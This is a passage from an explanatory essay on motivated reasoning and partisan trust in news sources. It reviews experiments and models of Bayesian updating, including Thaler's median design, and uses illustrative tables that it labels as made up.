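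A motive can also distort beliefs that people do not care about. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little assumes that people want all their beliefs to be accurate and have directional motives only for a few core ones. To keep their beliefs consistent, they may then distort related ones, such as whether scientific evidence supports their party's policies. Trust in a website could be another such belief. Anna has no feelings about the website, but her wish for A to be true has raised her trust in it from 50% to 60%. Her trust gap is what Bayes' rule implies for her current beliefs, but it would disappear without the motive.

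A researcher could detect a motivated prior by comparing Anna's 80% with the 50% that her evidence supports. That is feasible for a new question in a laboratory, where the experimenter supplies all the evidence, but not for a political belief that someone has formed over decades. The other option is to create or change the motive and see whether beliefs follow. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that most scholars now think a successful test must manipulate directional motives experimentally, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Little and Nunnari's experiments on the order of information use this approach. But a motive created ten minutes ago has had little time to shape a prior, so these experiments cannot show how much wishful thinking people bring with them.

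### Why some researchers still see a motive

One reply from those who believe that partisanship distorts judgement is to look at subjects on which people have almost no prior beliefs. Kahan's research group argues in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* that political outlook determines the weight people give to evidence. If so, partisans should disagree even when the subject is new to them, as they did over nanotechnology.

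Anna and Ben would disagree about a new subject too. Suppose the website now reports claim B, about a technology that neither has heard of, and both start at 50%. After the single report on A, Anna expects the website to be right 74% of the time and Ben expects 64%, so these are also their posteriors for B. If they have instead read five reports that suited Anna, the figures are 85% and 51%. Anna now believes the claim and Ben has barely moved, although they started with the same prior on B and read the same report. Kahan's evidence rules out an explanation based on priors about nanotechnology, but not one based on trust that people have built up on other subjects.

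The philosopher Daniel Williams gives a broader reply in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023). He first concedes that the usual evidence for partisan bias is consistent with theories that involve no motives. For example, Americans' beliefs about abortion predict their beliefs about climate change and the minimum wage, although the subjects have no obvious logical connection. Party loyalty could explain this, but so could the fact that supporters of different parties have different friends, experiences and sources of news. Hardly anyone can check climate science personally, and trusting people who share one's values can be a sensible way to avoid deception.

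Williams argues that progress requires a better theory of why party attachment would motivate anyone to hold a biased belief. He proposes that partisans want to advance their party's interests, and that this unconsciously turns them into something like its press secretaries. He defends the theory as the best explanation of a wide range of findings taken together, and some of them do fit it well. When a party switches its position, some of its supporters quickly and substantially revise their beliefs, and the most politically knowledgeable citizens seem to be the most influenced by party. But a voter who regards the party as an expert adviser might also change position when it does, and well-informed voters are the ones who would know that it had done so.

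The best reply to the Bayesian explanation is that researchers can make almost any set of beliefs look Bayesian if they may freely choose a person's prior and view of the source. Shmaya and Yariv prove that Bayes' rule requires only that the prior be a weighted average of the possible posteriors, with some weight on each. Showing that a Bayesian could have produced a trust gap is therefore weak evidence that one did. The same objection applies to motivated reasoning, since a sufficiently flexible motive can also explain almost anything.

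### How small biases can grow into large differences in trust

In many models of learning, differences in initial beliefs, like those between Anna and Ben, fade as people see more news. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show how a small bias can instead produce large and lasting differences, even among people who process an unlimited amount of news by Bayes' rule.

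In the model, a new factual question arises in each period, such as how well masks prevent disease or how much fraud occurred in an election. Nobody learns the true answer. Each question has a conservative position and an opposite liberal one, and neither side is closer to the truth on average. A person sees a report from a news source and also forms a rough view of her own from logic, memory or direct experience.

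Each source has an accuracy *α*, the correlation between its reports and the truth, and a bias *β*, the correlation between its reports and the conservative position. The person's own reasoning has an accuracy *a* and a bias *b*, defined in the same way. The accuracy *a* is low because few people can work out the extent of election fraud for themselves, and in the basic version of the model, she knows how low it is. The crucial assumption is that she is certain her reasoning has no political bias, though it may have a little.

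She uses her own reasoning as a yardstick. Over many periods, she learns how strongly a source's reports correlate with her own views, and this correlation is *aα* + *bβ*. Since she is sure that *b* is zero, she attributes the whole correlation to the source's accuracy and divides by *a*. Her trust in the source, meaning the accuracy she believes it has, is therefore

$$\text{trust} = \frac{a\alpha + b\beta}{a} = \alpha + \frac{b}{a}\,\beta$$

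If *b* is zero, she learns the source's true accuracy however noisy her reasoning is, because the noise averages out over time. Otherwise, her error is the source's bias multiplied by *b*/*a*. This ratio can be large even when *b* is tiny, if *a* is tiny too. Someone who knows she is a poor judge expects even a perfect source to agree with her only slightly more often than chance, so she reads a little extra agreement as strong evidence of accuracy.

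The next table applies the formula to made-up values. The conservative's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.10 and a bias of 0.08, and the liberal's has the same accuracy and a bias of −0.08. The bias accounts for less than 1% of the variation in either person's reasoning.

| Source | True accuracy | Bias | Conservative's trust | Liberal's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral newspaper | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
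| Right-leaning channel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Left-leaning channel | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Pure conservative propaganda | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The newspaper is the most accurate source, but each partisan trusts a slanted channel more. The conservative even trusts worthless propaganda more than the newspaper, while the liberal believes the truth tends to be the opposite of what the propaganda reports. A person in the model follows the source she trusts most, and the more she trusts it, the more closely her beliefs about the facts match its reports.

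Gentzkow and colleagues measure the resulting disagreement on a scale from 0, where partisans' beliefs are identical, to 1, where they are exact opposites. They work out a case in which people are unsure how accurate their own reasoning is and can choose from a wide range of sources. If the bias in a person's reasoning is as large as its accuracy, so that *a* = *b*, her favourite source has an accuracy and a bias of about 0.71 each. She comes to trust this source completely, and disagreement is

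$$\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Disagreement here depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*, so it is one half whether both are 0.1 or 0.01. When disagreement is one half, conservatives' and liberals' beliefs about the facts are uncorrelated. As *a* falls towards zero with *b* fixed, disagreement approaches 1.

People in the model also develop the kind of partisan prior that Anna and Ben had. A conservative who knows the parties' positions notices that her conclusions tend to match the conservative position. Since she thinks her reasoning is unbiased, she infers that conservatives are usually closer to the truth, and she starts each new question with that expectation. She also comes to see neutral sources as biased against her side.

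Reading a wider range of sources may not reduce disagreement. When all the available sources are neutral, conservatives and liberals trust them equally and agree about the facts. But when slanted sources are also available, someone who reads everything can combine the reports into a mixture that matches her own bias. In some cases, people then disagree more than they would if each could read only one source, because they would have chosen the neutral one. A large trust gap can therefore arise without one-sided exposure to news.

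People in the model use Bayes' rule to learn about sources from the correlations they observe and to form beliefs about the facts from the reports, but the rule does not produce the bias in their own reasoning. Gentzkow and colleagues leave the origin of that bias open and suggest that it could come from motivated reasoning, selective memory, or the experiences most familiar to someone from a liberal or conservative background. People's certainty that their reasoning is unbiased is technically a prior, so it does not break Bayes' rule. But it assigns zero probability to the truth, so no amount of evidence can correct it. The main results still hold if people admit to a small bias, as long as they rule out a large one.

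However, it is hard to avoid taking some standard of accuracy for granted. Gentzkow and colleagues show that a person with no source of truth to rely on could never learn whom to trust, because she could not tell an accurate source from a useless one or from one that is always wrong. They also cite earlier work by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz in which fully Bayesian people disagree permanently because they start with very slightly different views about how sources work.

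The model is compatible with motivated reasoning, since the small bias it starts from could come from a motive. But it shows that the size of a trust gap is a poor measure of the strength of the motive behind it. Even if an experiment that isolates a single judgement found only a slight distortion, that might be enough to produce the gaps in surveys. Whether it is enough depends on the value of *b*/*a* for real readers, which the theory does not supply.

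### What if people doubt the stated account of a source?

Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty by telling participants how a message came about, as Cefala and colleagues did with reports that had a 75% chance of being correct. But participants must also decide whether to believe the experimenter. In *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) work out how a Bayesian would behave if she did not fully believe what she was told.

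In their model, she gives the stated account a weight of *τ*, which measures her trust in it, and gives the remaining weight to an alternative account of her own. She then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture:

$$P(\text{message}\mid\text{claim}) = \tau \times \text{stated probability} + (1-\tau) \times \text{alternative probability}$$

Suppose a Bayesian reader is 80% sure that a source's reports are as accurate as stated, and thinks they are otherwise coin tosses. If the stated accuracy is 75%, she expects a report to be right 70% of the time (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50%), so it moves her belief from 50% to 70% rather than 75%. An experimenter who used the stated accuracy would conclude that she updates too little.

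A partisan alternative causes more trouble. A Republican might think there is an 80% chance that the stated account is true, but suspect that the researchers otherwise send reports favourable to Democrats regardless of the truth. For her, a report that favours Republicans has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.20 = 3, as the researchers intended. A report that favours Democrats has a ratio of 0.80/0.40 = 2, because she suspects the researchers might send it whether or not it is true. She therefore gives more weight to congenial reports, as a directional motive would lead her to do, even though she doesn't want either answer to be true.

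Noor and Yang identify a way to detect such distrust. Bayes' rule depends only on the ratio of a message's probabilities under the two hypotheses, so a message with probabilities of 90% and 30% should have the same effect as one with probabilities of 9% and 3%. Someone who doubts the stated account will violate this property, which they call homogeneity, because receiving a message that was supposed to be very rare is a reason to suspect that the account is wrong. They compare this to an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so improbable that the recipient starts to suspect a scam.

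If a reader has 80% trust in the stated account and her alternative is a coin toss, the common message moves her from 50% to 71%, but the rare one only to 58%. Her trust in the stated account rises slightly after the common message, to 83%, but drops to 32% after the rare one. The non-Bayesian rules that Noor and Yang compare with their model all preserve homogeneity, so a violation is evidence for distrust and against those rules. They cite two other papers from 2026 which suggest that distrust is common. In Saeed's, making a message proportionally rarer changed people's average posteriors. In Hu's, 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in the account they received.

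Both benchmarks have drawbacks. The stated account gives a definite number, but a participant can miss it either by reasoning badly or by disbelieving the instructions. Using the participant's own account isolates the reasoning, but a researcher who can choose that account after seeing the answers can justify almost any answer. Noor and Yang try to limit this freedom by requiring a plausible story about why the person doubts the information, and their model allows only one level of trust and one alternative for a given sender.

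For detecting motives, the participant's own account is in principle the better standard, provided that researchers measure it or test what it implies. For instance, they could have the same source send messages about neutral subjects. If participants doubt the experimenter in general, they should respond less to those messages too. A suspicion that applies only to unwelcome political messages is harder to classify. The Republican may have learned from experience that university researchers lean left, or she may suspect them because she dislikes what they told her. In the second case, the motive still affects her judgement, but through her view of the senders rather than her reading of the message.

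## What happens when people are told how accurate a message is?

The older way to get a Bayesian benchmark is to tell participants how often a message is correct, which fixes the likelihood ratio. Researchers call such a message a known-accuracy signal. Participants estimate the probability that a claim is true, receive the signal, and then estimate it again. The researcher compares the second estimate with the one Bayes' rule implies.

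Suppose a participant thinks a claim is 40% likely to be true, and a signal that is right 75% of the time indicates that it is true. The prior odds are 2 to 3. This signal is three times as probable if the claim is true (75%) as if it is false (25%), so the likelihood ratio is 3. The posterior odds are therefore 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the signal had indicated that the claim was false, the likelihood ratio would have been 1/3 and the posterior probability 18%.

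This benchmark does not depend on what the participant thinks of any newspaper. The experiment tests whether people respond more strongly to signals that suit them, but it does not measure trust, because the experimenter has already set how much they should trust the signal.

### Separate weights for good and bad news

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so researchers can estimate how people update with an ordinary regression:

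$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = d\,\ln(\text{prior odds}) + c_G \ln(3)\,G - c_B \ln(3)\,B + \varepsilon$$

Good news is a signal that points towards the answer the participant would like to be true. *G* is 1 for good news and 0 otherwise, and *B* is 1 for bad news and 0 otherwise. The weights *c_G* and *c_B* are the exponent *c* from the earlier formula, estimated separately for good and bad news, and *ε* is random error. For a Bayesian, *d*, *c_G* and *c_B* all equal 1.

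The table uses made-up weights for a participant who wants the claim to be true but initially puts its probability at 40%. The weight on the prior is 1 throughout.

| How the participant updates | *c_G* | *c_B* | Belief after good news | Belief after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 67% | 18% |
| Conservatism | 0.6 | 0.6 | 56% | 26% |
| Motive to believe the claim | 0.8 | 0.4 | 62% | 30% |
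| Confirmation bias | 0.4 | 0.8 | 51% | 22% |

Conservatism lowers the weights on good news (*c_G*) and bad news (*c_B*) equally, so a low *c_B* alone is not evidence of a motive. Motivated reasoning makes *c_G* larger than *c_B*, whatever their level. Unlike conservatism, confirmation bias also raises *c_G* above *c_B* for someone who already believes what they would like to believe.

The motive term *M* also produces a gap between the weights on good and bad news. It adds ln *M* to the log odds after either kind of news, which strengthens the response to good news and weakens the response to bad news. When every signal has a likelihood ratio of 3, the gap is 2 ln *M* / ln 3, or 0.74 for an *M* of 1.5.

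### Learning political facts from a computer

In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) applied this method to American politics. He gave 990 Mechanical Turk workers two factual statements each, one favourable to each party. One statement was that median household income fell by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012, under President Obama, which is true. Participants stated the probability that a statement was true, then received four signals from a computer, each with a 75% chance of being correct, and stated a new probability after each one.

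In every round, participants could win ten cents through a method called crossover scoring. The computer draws a random percentage. If the draw is higher than the probability the participant gave that a statement is true, the participant enters a lottery with that percentage chance of winning the prize. Otherwise, the participant wins only if the statement is true. Someone who believes a statement is 70% likely to be true should want the lottery whenever it offers a better than 70% chance, so they should report 70%.

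On all of Hill's six statements, Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the truth on average. On household income, Democrats went from 50% to 70% and Republicans from 63% to 74%, so a 13-point party gap shrank to about 3 points. But they moved less than a Bayesian would. Three correct signals and one wrong one would take a Bayesian from the overall average prior of 57.8% to 92.5%, but the actual average posterior was 73.5%.

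Hill estimated that participants put a weight of 0.61 on the prior and 0.73 on the signal. He then split the signals by whether they agreed with the participant's first answer. The weight was 1.06 for signals that agreed, which is statistically indistinguishable from the weight of 1 that Bayes' rule implies, and 0.59 for signals that disagreed.

Hill describes this gap as a modest motivated bias, but he splits the results by what people believed at the start, not by what they wanted to be true. The gap therefore measures confirmation bias, and two of his own results suggest that wishes contributed little. Party supporters showed no larger a gap than the whole sample after he accounted for their first answers. In a second experiment, with 395 people, he added a question about the length of the day in Doha, Qatar, for which people presumably had no preferred answer. The gap was 0.31 for Doha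 and 0.44 for political facts, a difference well within the margin of error.

Hill's data contain some hints of a motive, though. Self-described liberals and conservatives showed more bias than moderates, and people who vote in primary elections showed more than those who don't. In *Political ideology, mood response, and the confirmation bias*, Dickinson (2022) also gave 503 people noisy signals about political statements, and found bias in favour of signals that suited their ideology. Participants reported a worse mood after reading political material that clashed with their views, so they probably cared which answers were true. But ideology predicts both what people want to be true and what they already believe, so either could explain this bias.

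In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) told 603 Americans, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, that a signal was right either 65% or 90% of the time. On average, participants put a weight of 0.55 on their prior and 0.46 on the signal. The weight on the signal was 0.09 lower for politically charged statements than for neutral ones, such as one about what rhino horn is made of. Participants were more cautious about politics, but the estimate combines welcome and unwelcome signals, so it can't show whether they gave more weight to the welcome ones.

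A newer project drops the stated accuracy and uses messages that are always true. In *(Mis-)perceptions of politically motivated reasoning*, Musolff and Yanay (2025) plan to ask 800 Republicans and Democrats to estimate political and neutral statistics, tell them whether the true figure is higher or lower, and let them revise their estimates. Their trial registry entry still listed no results in June 2026.

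### Are reflective people closer to the benchmark?

If people use their intelligence to defend their side, the most reflective partisans should depart furthest from Bayes' rule, and in their party's favour. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020) with 16 political statements, eight favourable to each party. In their first study, 492 Mechanical Turk workers rated each statement from 0 to 100 and then saw the word "true" or "false", which was correct two times in three. After going through all 16, they rated them again. They also took a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test.

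People with higher scores on the test ended up closer to the Bayesian benchmark. The rank correlation between score and distance from the benchmark was −0.20 in the first study and −0.18 in a second study with 992 people. These effects are small, and they were weaker still when Tappin and his co-authors measured distance as a ratio instead of a difference. To check whether random drift in people's answers explained the result, they repeated the first study with the signals hidden, and the correlation disappeared.

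In the first study, high scorers updated roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, whether or not a signal favoured their party. Low scorers moved too far after unfavourable signals and not far enough after favourable ones. High scorers therefore responded more than low scorers to favourable signals and less to unfavourable ones. Without the Bayesian benchmark, this difference might have looked like partisan bias that grows with reflection.

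Tappin and colleagues found little partisan bias of any kind. They caution that the statements they used were clearly partisan but did not concern entrenched issues such as gun control, where motives may be stronger.

Belief in a claim may not be a good measure of trust in the evidence for it. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee read about research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. They rated the research more negatively than men and light drinkers did, yet substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. Their ratings alone would have suggested that they had rejected the research. A partisan might similarly criticise an unwelcome report but still learn from it, so a gap in trust need not produce an equally large gap in beliefs.

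### Messages from members of the other party

In Hill's experiment, the signals came from a computer. In *Group Identity and Belief Formation* (2023), Bauer, Chen and colleagues tested how people respond to messages from Democrats or Republicans. They ran three waves of experiments with a panel of Americans, starting with 1,005 people in the week before the 2020 presidential election.

In the first wave, participants predicted public health and unemployment figures for September 2021 under each possible president. They expected better figures if their preferred candidate won. They then read summaries of two news articles, one from a left-leaning source and one from a right-leaning one, and could revise their predictions. In their new predictions, participants gave 62% to 80% of the weight to their old ones. Bauer and his co-authors present this as a departure from Bayesian updating, but this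 part of the study has no real benchmark, because nobody knows how far a news article should move a forecast.

The second wave, three months later, used a simpler task. Participants guessed whether an urn held more green or more yellow marbles, starting from even odds, after seeing the guesses of people who had drawn marbles from it. Participants gave 33% more weight to guesses by members of their own party. The researchers truthfully told half the participants that Democrats and Republicans guessed equally well, but this half still gave more weight to their own party's guesses.

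Bauer and colleagues explain this with what they call source utility, a preference for information from one's own group regardless of its content or usefulness. This is not a directional motive in the usual sense, because nobody had a political reason to want the marbles to be green. It could still produce a trust gap between news outlets. People may discount a report because of who published it, even if they don't object to its conclusion.

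The effect came mainly from people who also favoured their own group in a separate task of dividing money between other people, which supports an explanation based on group loyalty. However, participants may not have fully believed that the two parties guessed equally well, in which case a Bayesian would also have given more weight to one side.

### Good and bad news about oneself

What people want to be true in politics is hard to separate from what they already believe. Many economists have therefore studied people's beliefs about their own ability, where they can safely assume that most people want to have done well. In a typical experiment, participants take an intelligence test, state the probability that they scored in the top half, and receive signals about whether they did. Hill based his political experiment on one of these, by Möbius and colleagues.

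The results are mixed. Thaler, drawing on Benjamin's review, reports that Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues find that people give more weight to good news than to bad, while Ertac, Coutts and Barron, in separate studies, do not. Barron studied purely financial outcomes, where self-image plays no part, so Barron's result is weaker evidence against a self-image motive than Ertac's or Coutts's.

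Findings disagree even when the motive is money. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), participants judged which of two urns a computer had selected. Sometimes they were paid more if it had selected a particular urn, and this shifted their reported beliefs towards that urn. The shift was larger among people who appeared to adopt whichever explanation best fitted the signals than among people who updated like Bayesians. A motive may therefore have more influence when it is unclear how a message came about.

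Expecting to learn the truth may also reduce wishful thinking. *Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022) cites an experiment by Drobner in which people favoured good news more strongly when they did not expect to find out the answer at the end. If this also holds in politics, laboratory studies that reveal the answers may understate the bias, because readers seldom find out for certain whether a news story is true.

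Bolte and Fan's own experiment shows that a motive can affect how people judge sources, with almost no effect on their beliefs about the claim itself. Participants took an intelligence test and later received two signals about whether they had scored in the top half. A computer had prepared two independent reports, each with a two-thirds chance of being correct. The first signal was always the first report. The second was equally likely to be the other report or a repeat of the first, and participants did not know which.

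When two signals match, the second is more likely to be a repeat, because independent signals sometimes disagree and a repeat never does. A Bayesian who started at 50% would give a 36% chance that the second signal was new. Participants thought it was new much more often than that. They also rated the second signal about 4 percentage points more likely to be new when both signals were good news than when both were bad, after Bolte and Fan adjusted for test performance and the Bayesian answer. This difference did not appear in a control group that received the same kinds of signals about a ball drawn from an urn.

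But when Bolte and Fan looked at participants' beliefs about their own scores, the weight on good news was 0.641 and the weight on bad news was 0.621, a difference that could easily be chance. They calculate that a 5-point bias about whether a signal was new could raise the weight on good news by at most 0.03. This is a good reason to ask people directly what they think of a source, which may reveal a bias too small to detect in their beliefs about a claim.

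### Why underreaction and noise hide a small motive

People in experiments usually underreact to informative signals, a pattern called conservatism, as Thaler notes. In paid experiments, Benjamin found an average weight of 0.38 on the signal and 0.43 on the prior, as Agranov and Detkova report. Some researchers conclude that conservatism matters far more than motivated reasoning. That may be true in these experiments, but underreaction also makes any effect of motive smaller and harder to detect.

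Suppose a motive leads people to treat a welcome signal as 78% accurate when it is 75% accurate. If they otherwise follow Bayes' rule, the signal moves their belief from 50% to 78% instead of 75%, a difference of 3 points. If they gave the signal a weight of only 0.38, their belief would move to 61.8% instead of 60.3%, a difference of 1.5 points.

Researchers have to find this difference among very erratic answers. In Hill's main regression, the typical error was 2.36 on the log-odds scale, more than twice the 1.10 by which a signal should move a Bayesian's belief. An error of that size would move a belief from 50% to 91%. Each round of the game consisted of one statement and four signals, and in about a quarter of the political rounds the participant never changed their first answer.

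Averaging over many people helps, but perhaps not enough. Hill's estimate of the gap between agreeing and disagreeing signals had a standard error of 0.12. If a comparison of good and bad political news were equally precise, it would need a gap of about 0.24 to be statistically significant. This corresponds to an *M* of 1.14, enough to move a partisan from 50% to 53%. An *M* of that size is close to the 15% increase in odds that Angelucci and Prat found for stories one standard deviation more favourable to a person's party. A motive of that strength could therefore exist without Hill's experiment reliably detecting it.

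Errors in reported beliefs can also look like motivated reasoning. Suppose a partisan thinks a welcome claim is 70% likely but carelessly reports 50%, and then receives a message she is told is 75% accurate. After bad news, Bayes' rule lowers her actual belief to 44%, while a researcher who relies on her report expects 25%. After good news, her belief rises to 87.5%, while the researcher expects 75%. She seems to resist bad news and overreact to good news, even though she only misreported her prior.

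Other partisans will err in the opposite direction, but the errors do not cancel out, because the regression gives noisy reported priors too little weight. Partisans' real beliefs tend to lean towards their party, so some of the lean that the reported prior misses will appear as extra weight on good news. Noise could likewise explain part of the gap Hill found between signals that agreed and disagreed with people's first answers, including the gap for Doha.

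The low weights on the prior in these studies, mostly between 0.5 and 0.65, are consistent with people reporting their priors imprecisely, although people may also genuinely neglect their priors. Agranov and Detkova found more direct evidence that reported priors are imprecise. Participants who claimed to be completely certain of an answer lowered their confidence to 63% on average after a signal that contradicted it, whereas a Bayesian who was certain would not have changed their confidence.

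### When people doubt the stated accuracy

A participant can reject a signal and still accept its stated accuracy. If someone is 95% sure that a statement is false and a signal with 75% accuracy reports that it is true, Bayes' rule implies that the signal is probably wrong. If the participant instead doubts the 75% figure, the likelihood ratio changes, and so does the Bayesian benchmark.

Doubt about only one side's messages causes the most trouble. The Republican who suspected researchers of favouring Democrats had likelihood ratios of 3 for welcome reports and 2 for unwelcome ones. The regression would give her a weight of 1 on welcome reports and 0.63 on unwelcome ones, which looks like a strong directional motive.

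People misjudge how accurate the two parties are. In *Fact Polarization*, Burdea, Minozzi and Woon asked participants how many Republicans and how many Democrats out of 100 had correctly judged a statement to be true or false. Participants rated their own party about 9 percentage points more accurate than the other, although the two parties had been equally accurate on all the statements used.

Burdea and colleagues found that this bias was largest among people who felt coldest towards the other party. They found little consistent evidence that it depended on how much people knew about that party. A Bayesian with these biased beliefs would give more weight to messages from their own side, but the beliefs themselves may come from dislike of the other party.

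One solution is to ask participants how accurate they think the signals are. In their second study, Tappin and colleagues told participants only that the signals were right more often than not. After each signal, participants estimated the signals' overall accuracy, and the researchers used that estimate to calculate the benchmark. On average, participants' beliefs fell well short of it. In the first study, where the benchmark used the stated accuracy of two-thirds, their beliefs had been fairly close. Tappin and colleagues infer that some people in the first study did not apply the figure they were given.

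However, using participants' own estimates of accuracy can conceal a motive. If a partisan lowers her estimate of the signals' accuracy whenever she receives bad news, the benchmark calculated from that estimate will be a smaller change in belief. She could then match the benchmark exactly, even though her wishes determined how much she trusted the signals. To detect this, a researcher needs a benchmark for the trust judgement itself, which Thaler's median design provides.

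## How can a message be made uninformative about its source?

Anna trusted the website more after it reported A because she already thought A was 80% likely to be true. A reader who thought A was exactly 50% likely would have learned nothing about the website, whatever it reported. Thaler's median design puts every participant in that reader's position. He asks each person for the number that they think the correct answer is equally likely to be above or below. He then sends them a message saying either that the answer is above that number or that it is below it, and asks whether the message came from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong.

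The design needs only this one number from each person on each question. Thaler points out that earlier researchers mostly had to use questions with two possible answers, or ask many questions to map out everything a participant believed. His method works for almost any factual question with a numerical answer. He ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in June 2018 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2024.

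### One participant and one question

A hypothetical Republican, Walter, reaches the question about murder under President Obama. He first reads that some people blame Obama's leniency for a rise in violent crime, while others deny that his reforms caused one. He then sees the rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, 54 per million Americans, and is asked for the rate in 2016.

Walter enters three numbers. His guess is 57, which is his median. His lower bound is 52, because he sees a 25% chance that the answer is below that, and his upper bound is 64, because he sees a 25% chance that it is above that. The main test does not use the bounds, but Thaler uses them to measure overconfidence and to check whether people's beliefs are lopsided.

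The next page repeats the question and adds a message: "The answer is less than your previous guess of 57.0." A computer has picked the message's source at random from True News, which is always right, and Fake News, which is always wrong. The correct answer is 53, so this message came from True News. Fake News would have sent "greater than". Walter does not know the answer, so he judges the source by picking one of eleven options, from a 0/10 to a 10/10 chance that the message came from True News. This choice is his news assessment.

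Thaler assumes that Republicans would like the murder rate to have been higher under a Democratic president. The message "less than" is therefore anti-party news for Walter and would be pro-party news for a Democrat. The trust gap is the difference between people's average assessments of the two kinds of news.

Half the participants also guess the murder rate again on the same page. Thaler records whether this second guess moves in the direction of the message, moves against it or stays the same.

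The design works because each message is tailored to the recipient's guess. Republicans in the study guessed a murder rate of about 56 on average, and Democrats about 50. If everyone had received a message that the rate was above 53, the typical Republican would have found it more plausible than the typical Democrat, and so would have had reason to trust its source more even without motivated reasoning. In the median design, this difference in priors should not affect the assessments.

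Tailoring also removes the effect of earlier wishful thinking. Perhaps Walter's wish for crime to rise under Obama has already moved his median to 57 from the 53 he would otherwise have guessed. The message refers to 57, so a gap has to come from a motive that acts again when he reads the message.

### Why the direction should not matter to a Bayesian

Call the correct answer *θ* and Walter's median *μ*. True News sends "greater than" when *θ* is above *μ*, and Fake News sends it when *θ* is below *μ*. Walter's guess means that he considers these two possibilities equally likely, so

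$$P(\text{greater}\mid\text{True News}) = P(\theta>\mu) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(\text{greater}\mid\text{Fake News}) = P(\theta<\mu) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The likelihood ratio is 1 for both "greater than" and "less than". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by 1, so Walter's news assessment should equal the probability he gave to True News before he read the message.

Suppose Walter starts out 60% sure that a message will come from True News. The table shows what he should expect in 100 such situations.

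| Source | Murder rate above 57 | Murder rate below 57 |
|---|---|---|
| True News (60 cases) | 30 × "greater than" | 30 × "less than" |
| Fake News (40 cases) | 20 × "less than" | 20 × "greater than" |

Walter expects 50 "greater than" messages and 50 "less than" messages, with 30 of each coming from True News. Whichever message he gets, the probability that it came from True News is still 60%. If the message had instead referred to a number that Walter thought the answer was 70% likely to exceed, he should put that probability at 78% after "greater than" and 39% after "less than", so Bayesian updating alone would produce a gap of 39 points.

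The message can still be informative about the murder rate, even though it is uninformative about its source. True News always sends the correct message, and the other source always sends the wrong one. If Walter is 60% sure that the message comes from True News, he should now be 60% sure that the rate is below 57, and his second guess should fall to between 52 and 57. After the opposite message, it should rise. A Bayesian therefore follows welcome and unwelcome messages equally often. If Walter thinks the two sources are equally likely, he learns nothing about the murder rate either, so his second guess should be the same as his first.

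The derivation assumes that Walter thinks his guess has no chance of being exactly right. When a guess was exactly right, which happened 0.7% of the time, the participant skipped the assessment page.

The result also holds if Fake News is sometimes right. A source that is right with probability *α* in both directions sends "greater than" with probability *α*/2 + (1 − *α*)/2, which is always one half, so any two such sources would do. Researchers can therefore ask similar questions about less extreme sources. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* describes a 2026 experiment by Avtar and Ballyk in which participants received information that mattered to their self-image and judged whether it came from the more informative of two sources. The advantage of a source that is always wrong is that trusting the message is the same as believing its content, so a wish about the murder rate bears directly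 on the news assessment.

Little and Nunnari call the design a "particularly sharp" way to test whether people respond differently to good and bad news. They add that its messages are unlike real political information, which is rarely a statement about the reader's own guess.

### Why other biases predict no gap

The design also distinguishes motivated reasoning from several ordinary errors in reasoning. In the formula with room for error, the exponent on the likelihood ratio, *c*, has no effect here because the ratio is 1. This holds even if *c* differs between good and bad news. The exponent on the prior odds, *d*, can raise or lower a person's trust, but it does so by the same amount after both messages.

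The table applies this to someone who starts out 60% sure that the message comes from True News. Base-rate neglect means giving the prior too little weight (*d* below 1). The sizes of the biases are illustrative.

| How the participant reasons | Trust after pro-party news | Trust after anti-party news | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Conservatism (*c* = 0.38) | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
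| Base-rate neglect (*d* = 0.43) | 54% | 54% | 0 points |
| Confirmation bias as extra weight on the prior (*d* = 1.5) | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| Confirmation bias as extra weight on agreeing evidence (*c* = 1.2 or 0.8) | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Motive (*M* = 1.2 for pro-party news, 1/1.2 for anti-party news) | 64% | 56% | 9 points |

With known-accuracy signals, a researcher has to detect the small effect of a motive in a response that conservatism has already distorted. Thaler avoids this problem by making the correct response zero. Conservatism could not then create a gap where there was no motive, but it might still shrink the gap if a motive distorts the likelihood ratio itself, as Kahan proposes, because a person who underreacts to evidence would also underreact to the distortion.

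A result of zero would not rule out every kind of motivated reasoning, because the design cannot detect a motive that only makes people give more weight to good evidence than to bad, as in Benjamin's model.

The result for confirmation bias also depends on how researchers model it. In these models, evidence fits a belief if the belief makes the evidence more probable. Walter thinks the answer is as likely to be below 57 as above it, so neither message fits his beliefs better. But he also believes that murder became more common under Obama, and "greater than 57" may sound more consistent with that. The formula doesn't account for people favouring messages that match their general picture of the world even when they consider the alternative equally probable. Such people would show a gap without wanting anything to be true.

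### How a motive produces a gap

In Thaler's model, a motivated reasoner weighs the prior and the evidence as a Bayesian would, but adds a term for what he would like to be true. If *a* is the news assessment, *p* is the prior probability of True News and *x* is the message, then

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln(\text{likelihood ratio}) + \varphi\,\big[m(\text{True},x) - m(\text{Fake},x)\big]$$

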